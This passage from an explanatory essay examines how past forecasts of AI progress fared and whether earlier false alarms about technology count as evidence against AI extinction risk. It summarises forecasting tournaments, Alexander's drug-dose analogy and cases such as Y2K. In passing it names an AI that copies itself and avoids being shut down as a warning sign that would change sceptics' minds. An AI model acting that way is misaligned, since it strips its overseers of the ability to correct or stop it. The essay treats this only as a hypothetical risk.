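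### What happened to the short-term forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four AI questions:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
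| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. But much the same advances in language models lay behind all four failures, so they are not separate.

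Both groups made the opposite mistake on climate technology, overestimating progress. The superforecasters expected machines to be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. The superforecasters' errors on AI therefore don't come from a general habit of denying change. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

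The institute also scored a simple algorithm that, like the rock in Alexander's essay, always predicted no change. Individual forecasters failed to beat it, or another algorithm that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the "no change" algorithm.

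More recent forecasts of AI progress have also tended to be too low. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of them, including his own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd expected faster progress than most, but still predicted that models would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would not solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of those problems in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

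Some forecasts were closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's median forecasts with that year's results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The forecast was badly wrong only on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where it was 20 percentage points too low. Todd also notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on GDP or employment yet.

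None of this shows that the superforecasters underestimated the risk of extinction. Someone can be wrong about how soon AI will win a mathematics medal and right that it won't kill everyone. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk. Faster progress is a reason to raise a low estimate that depended on slow progress. But the superforecasters had already estimated the risk if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. They put it at 1%, while the experts put it at 6%. Most of the gap would remain even if both groups agreed about the speed of progress.

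### What the two sides disagree about

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out where the rest of the gap comes from. It recruited 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, talking and looking for questions whose answers would change their minds. The median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 25% to 20% among the worried and from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics.

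Laziness is a poor explanation for the sceptics' low figure. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, against 31 for the worried group, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics were also about as confident as the worried group that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, giving this a 90% chance against the worried group's 88%.

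The groups disagreed about how long AI would then take to get far ahead of humans at everything, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Their estimates of the chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% and 30%.

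The Forecasting Research Institute found two general rules behind these differences. The sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, which is close to what is written on the futurist's rock. The worried group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones when they arrived, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. The sceptics also put less trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

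But they could say what would change their minds, which someone who merely repeats a rule cannot do. They wanted to see real demonstrations of danger, such as an AI that could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute illustrates how much such a question might matter with a sceptic who starts at 1%. If a warning sign with a 20% chance of appearing did appear, the sceptic would move up to 3.4%, and if it didn't, down to 0.4%. Even so, one of the best questions the two groups found would on average close only about 5% of the gap between them by 2030.

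Another informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. The institute thinks this is most likely because participants expect people they trust to change their minds only when new information comes out. Relying on peers this way is sensible for any one person. But if most of a group is waiting for the others to change their minds first, its members may take each other's silence as evidence that nothing new has come out, much as Banerjee's diners keep filing into restaurant A.

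## Past false alarms as an argument against AI risk, and the replies

People who dismiss AI risk because of past false alarms may mean that new technologies always frighten people, that predictions of doom always fail, or that AI safety advocates were wrong about earlier models. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

### Moral panics, failed prophecies and crying wolf

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm, a16z, invests in AI, made the argument about technology on the firm's website in June 2023, in what Fortune (2023) called a manifesto of nearly 7,000 words. He claimed that "every new technology that matters" has set off a moral panic, and gave electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet as examples. He cited Pessimists Archive, a project that collects old fears of new technology, as evidence. In DealBook Summit's *The A.I. Revolution* (2024), a panel discussion,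 the investor Sarah Guo said of trains, electricity and other inventions that each "was considered the end of the world at some point". Daniel Jeffries gave the example of coffee in a Twitter thread, saying that people once feared it and it turned out to be safe.

Andreessen concedes that many new technologies have had bad results and that a moral panic doesn't mean there is nothing to worry about. His main argument that AI won't kill everyone is that it is mathematics and code, has no goals, and will no more come alive than a toaster will. If he is right about that, his conclusion hardly depends on past panics over technologies such as electric lighting.

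Bailey (2023), in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, argues from predictions of doom. He gives four:

- In 1963 the philosopher Bertrand Russell put the odds at three to one against humanity surviving the century.
- In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that famine would kill hundreds of millions in the 1970s.
- In 1970 S. Dillon Ripley of the Smithsonian Institution expected three-quarters of animal species to be extinct by 2000.
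- In 2002 the geologist Colin Campbell predicted that oil production would peak around 2022, with consequences that might include human extinction.

Bailey concludes that fears about AI "should be taken with a grain of salt". But only Bertrand Russell gave odds on human extinction. If we compare his forecast with the view that there was no risk, humanity's survival to 2000 shifts the odds towards no risk by a factor of four. That is evidence against Russell's forecast, but only weak evidence about a different danger that other people warned of sixty years later.

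Ben Landau-Taylor's essay in Palladium is a better version of the argument because it explains why such predictions keep appearing. First, intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and their reasoning is usually sound. Then some of them describe vividly how it could happen within a decade or two, using much weaker arguments. Activists, journalists and novelists repeat the story without the caveats, and after twenty or thirty years most people lose interest. Landau-Taylor thinks the mistake is inferring that something will happen soon because it is possible in principle, and that people make it because stories of technological doom have a large audience.

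If Landau-Taylor is right, people would tell these stories whether or not the danger was real, so the stories' popularity has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is no more informative than a stone inscribed "THE END IS NEAR". But that only means we should ignore the popularity of the fear and look at the arguments. Landau-Taylor agrees that each prediction should be judged on its technical merits, and he accepts that technology has become more destructive since 1918.

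Kevin Roose, the *New York Times* columnist who moderated Guo's panel, said that AI safety advocates have a "crying wolf problem" because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world", and that people are starting to discount their predictions.

In "Heuristics That Almost Always Work" (2022), Alexander gives the same reply to everyone who cites past false alarms against AI risk. He accepts that most such fears come to nothing, and that this is a reason to start with a low estimate. But he denies that hearing another investor or columnist repeat this rule teaches anyone more about AI. The essay also gives no reason to think that AI is the exception.

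### Coffee, halibut and Rutherford

Alexander addresses the coffee argument in *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024). He compares it to saying that someone once wrongly believed halibut weren't fish, and therefore AI is a fish. He argues that everybody already knew at least one past fear had been mistaken, so learning that it was about coffee shouldn't change anyone's mind about AI.

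Alexander then considers a better reading, in which the coffee example may be meant to remind people of many other mistaken fears, such as those about marijuana and violent video games. He replies that people worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol, OxyContin and al-Qaeda. Anyone using the rule "this is probably just another panic" would first have to show that panics are more common than ignored dangers, and he doubts that anyone has shown this or could.

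This isn't quite the right comparison. To know how far to trust a warning, we need to know what share of warnings came true. Suppose history contained 100 warnings, of which 10 came true, and 50 disasters that nobody saw coming. The 50 disasters would show that silence is poor reassurance, but a warning would still have only a 10% chance of being right. (When the possible loss is large enough, 10% is plenty to act on.)

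Alexander also considers whether the mistaken fear of coffee could be one small piece of evidence among many, just as "Russia has good tanks" is a small reason to expect Russia to win a war. The strength of such evidence depends on how the speaker found it. If he was looking for anything that favoured Russia, the tanks are almost no evidence that it will win, because every large army is good at something. Similarly, someone who searches an archive of mistaken fears can find many examples like coffee without learning how many other fears were justified.

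Alexander finds the same flaw in a story told by people who, like him, worry about AI. The computer scientist Stuart Russell often points out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford declared nuclear chain reactions impossible less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to make one. Alexander had taken this as a warning against being too sure that superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, was impossible. But the story shows only that an expert was once wrong to call something impossible, and experts were right when they said the same of perpetual motion.

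His essay is a much better answer to Jeffries than to Landau-Taylor. He briefly considers the argument that doomsday predictions have a terrible record because the world has never ended. He objects that many of the usual examples, such as overpopulation, were never supposed to kill everyone, and that mass deaths do happen, as in the Black Death and the Second World War. That is a reasonable reply to most of Bailey's list, but it doesn't address the claim that people would be predicting an AI apocalypse now even without a good reason to expect one.

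### The doctor who was wrong three times

In December 2024 Alexander addressed the crying-wolf complaint in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*. In his example, a patient wants to take 100 mg of an experimental drug. The doctor says not to, because nobody knows if it is safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The doctor gives the same warning about 250 mg and 500 mg, and the patient is fine both times. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg, and dies.

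Alexander thinks critics of AI regulation made the patient's mistake over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for very large AI models. They said that safety advocates had panicked about models a hundredth and then a tenth of that size, and that those models had proved harmless.

How much credibility the doctor should lose depends on how confident the warnings were. Alexander supposes that we are split evenly between a theory on which each step has a 2% chance of disaster and a theory on which it has none. After three safe steps, our belief in the first theory should fall only from 50% to 48.5%. The same calculation for other warnings and longer runs gives:

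| Chance of disaster claimed for each step | Belief in the warning after 3 safe steps | After 10 | After 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 48.5% | 45% | 33% |
| 20% | 34% | 10% | 0.04% |
| 90% | 0.1% | practically 0 | practically 0 |

Each new model that causes no disaster therefore weakens the case for AI risk, but only slightly if the claim was that the risk is small, and much more if the claim was that each new model would probably kill everyone.

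Alexander limits the argument to dangers that grow. His counterexample is Penny Panic, who says before every election that the Republicans will make themselves dictators if they win. She can't use the doctor's defence, because nothing makes a dictatorship more likely with each election. He groups AI with the drug because it would be surprising if AI still couldn't hack important systems or help terrorists in 2500.

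One reader objected that this assumes what is in dispute. It does, but only in part, since few people would deny that a sufficiently powerful AI could help a terrorist. The claim that AI will at some point cause human extinction is much stronger, and Alexander's argument doesn't show that it follows.

### When quiet days should count

Another reader asked how many safe doses the doctor would have to see before admitting that the drug was harmless. Someone replied with a sum. Suppose you are 99% sure that an event will happen, and that if it does, it is equally likely to come on any of the next 1,000 days. After 990 quiet days, only 1% of the original chances remain in which it is still to come:

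P(it will happen) = (0.99 × 0.01) / (0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01) ≈ 49.7%

Your confidence that the event will ever happen should fall mostly late. After 500 quiet days you should still be 98% sure, and after 900 days 91%. Meanwhile, the chance that the event will happen the next day rises from 0.1% at the start to 5% after 990 days, even though by then you should be much less sure that it will happen at all.

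All of this depends on the deadline. If the event could come at any time in the next 10,000 days, 990 quiet days would still leave you 98.9% sure that it was coming. Someone who never sets a deadline never has to change their mind, which is what annoys critics most. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century’s Overpopulation Scare?* compares Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of shutting down AI development, to Ehrlich, who by its account still thinks he only got the dates wrong. It quotes Stewart Brand, a former supporter of Ehrlich, who asked "How many years do you have to not have the world end" before you decide that your reason for expecting it was wrong. Andreessen asks what would falsify the fear of AI.

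Some people who are worried about AI have given dates. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, predicted AI smarter than humans in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can say he was wrong until 2043. In early 2025 a writer who shares the worry about AI examined the complaint that the movement was crying wolf, and said the complaint would be fair if AI capable of disempowering humanity didn't appear within ten years. But these deadlines are for building the technology, and don't establish how long such an AI would have to behave well before people should stop worrying about it.

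It may also be better to count increases in AI's power than days. A patient who stays on 500 mg for a year learns little about how safe 1,000 mg is, and we learn more about AI from a year without a disaster if companies released much more powerful models during it. One of Alexander's readers thought that each safe increase also makes the next one safer, because people with plenty of practice at stopping misuse of today's AIs could probably contain one ten times larger. Another doubted this because the larger AI might be as far ahead of the smaller ones as humans are ahead of monkeys, and the smaller ones might not be trustworthy or on the same side.

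Bailey's alternative to a pause also depends on what people can learn from safe steps. He wants companies to proceed by trial and error, as OpenAI said it was doing by releasing less powerful systems first. This would work well for a drug that causes nausea at 500 mg, before the dose becomes fatal, but Alexander's patient felt fine until the dose that killed him. Someone who expects AI to cause survivable accidents before it can cause a fatal one has good reason to side with Bailey.

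### What a count of failed predictions leaves out

Alexander's defence of cautious warnings could apply to almost any alarm. A Victorian could have said that trains must become deadly to passengers at some speed, and that every journey so far had been safe only because the train was too slow. Evidence that a danger is growing has to come from the technology itself, whether trains or AI. Until someone has examined that evidence, a long record of failed predictions is a fair place to start. Even the Alignment Forum contributor who knew the case for AI risk well found that record a reason for scepticism.

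But the record of past predictions can't include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it. People counting past extinctions will find none, whether the risk was one in a million or one in three. This weakens the case against Bertrand Russell, although philosophers disagree about how much. It doesn't help Ehrlich, because billions of people would have survived the famine he predicted. A very dangerous century would probably also have had more disasters that killed, say, a third of humanity, and the survivors would have recorded those.

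A warning can also be mistaken for a false alarm because people acted on it and prevented the harm. Landau-Taylor lists pollution among the failed apocalypses and says the normal operation of industry solved it. Yet he also says that most wealthy countries made the improvements compulsory in the 1970s, and that industry replaced the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The Y2K bug is a similar case. Many older programs stored years as two digits and would have confused 2000 with 1900. Programmers had been fixing the bug for over a decade by the time the public heard about it. The United States and Russia also worked together to keep glitches in their early-warning systems from starting a nuclear war. When nothing much happened, many people decided the problem had never been real.

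Anyone can claim that their warning prevented a disaster, so it matters whether we can check. We can check this for Y2K, because the faulty code existed and programmers knew how to correct it. Having a known fix also makes Y2K a poor reason to relax about AI, since experts have not agreed on any method for making a superintelligent AI behave as intended.

### Which past cases resemble AI?

The failure rate also depends on what we compare AI with. Almost no new technology has threatened humanity, but the record for new weapons is less reassuring. Zucker, in *Against "Nothing Ever Happens"*, accepts that "things continue roughly as they were" is a sensible default for most questions, but thinks it fails when there is no good precedent. His example is Covid. On 31 January 2020, the news site Vox tweeted that the new virus would not be a deadly pandemic. A week later, Vox reporter Kelsey Piper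 wrote that too much was unknown to reassure anyone, though even she mentioned only tens of thousands of deaths.

Covid isn't a very good example of an event without precedent, because there had been earlier pandemics, including the 1918 influenza. The people who compared it with seasonal flu had picked the wrong precedent. It is much harder to tell which precedent is wrong for AI.

The false alarm most similar to AI risk may be the fear of "grey goo", tiny self-copying machines that would consume everything. In about 2005, campaigners warned of a nanotechnology arms race, expected the technology within ten years and wanted a single international body to control its development. Some of the people who took the danger seriously, including Yudkowsky, later worried about AI. Nobody built the machines, because the engineering proved far too difficult. This is a good reason to distrust confident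 dates from the same people. It is weaker evidence about whether self-copying machines would have been safe if someone had built them, and companies are already building powerful AI.

Some critics argue that danger from AI is implausible to begin with, so the people who warn of it must supply strong evidence. Those people reply that the critics are treating their own starting estimate as neutral. The record can't settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about which record to use.

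### Attempts to check the record

The writer who looked into the crying-wolf complaint also checked Guo's examples and found nobody who thought that trains or electricity would end the world. Victorian doctors worried that the motion of trains could drive passengers insane, and by-laws assigned "insane persons" to a separate carriage. New Yorkers feared electric wires after a series of fatal accidents, including one that killed a lineman named John Feeks in public. Some people did fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, but physicists were confident that it wouldn't.

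Landau-Taylor has a good counterexample to the writer's conclusion that in past panics either experts were largely unconcerned or the feared harm was much smaller than extinction. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, the former British prime minister, told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly from the air. Baldwin was neither ignorant nor worried about something minor. He was right that bombers would destroy cities, but European civilisation survived. Landau-Taylor estimates that the Second World War killed around 7% of Europe's population, about the same share as the Thirty Years' War.

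To test the complaint about earlier AI models, the writer asked on Twitter for a specific prediction of catastrophe that had already failed. None of the replies contained one, but fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and many of them shared the writer's views, so this isn't strong evidence that no such prediction exists. The replies did include some embarrassing proposals. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, set the lower limit for models that might pose an existential risk at 10^23 operations of training computation. Meta had already released a model above that limit for anyone to download. The proposal set a threshold too low rather than making a failed prediction, but people who heard about it could understandably have seen it as a false alarm.

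*The Doomers Were Right*, an October 2025 post by the blogger algon33, defends the old warnings. Looms did put textile workers out of work, books made people worse at memorising, and coffee houses helped revolutionaries to organise. The post accepts that the benefits were worth it and that "new tech is always good" would be a decent thing to write on a rock. One critic accused it of picking a few warnings that had some truth from a much larger number that had none. The post also counts a warning as right when only the milder part came true. For example, someone who said that coffee houses would destroy society was mostly wrong, even if some rebels met there.

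All of these writers chose their own examples. Another person worried about AI asked around for a proper dataset of past predictions of technological catastrophe, found that nobody knew of one, and proposed spending up to $20,000 to create it. The dataset would record, among other things, whether the people giving each warning were also building the technology, and whether their claims could have survived scrutiny at the time. Its compilers would still have to judge whether cases such as Y2K were false alarms.
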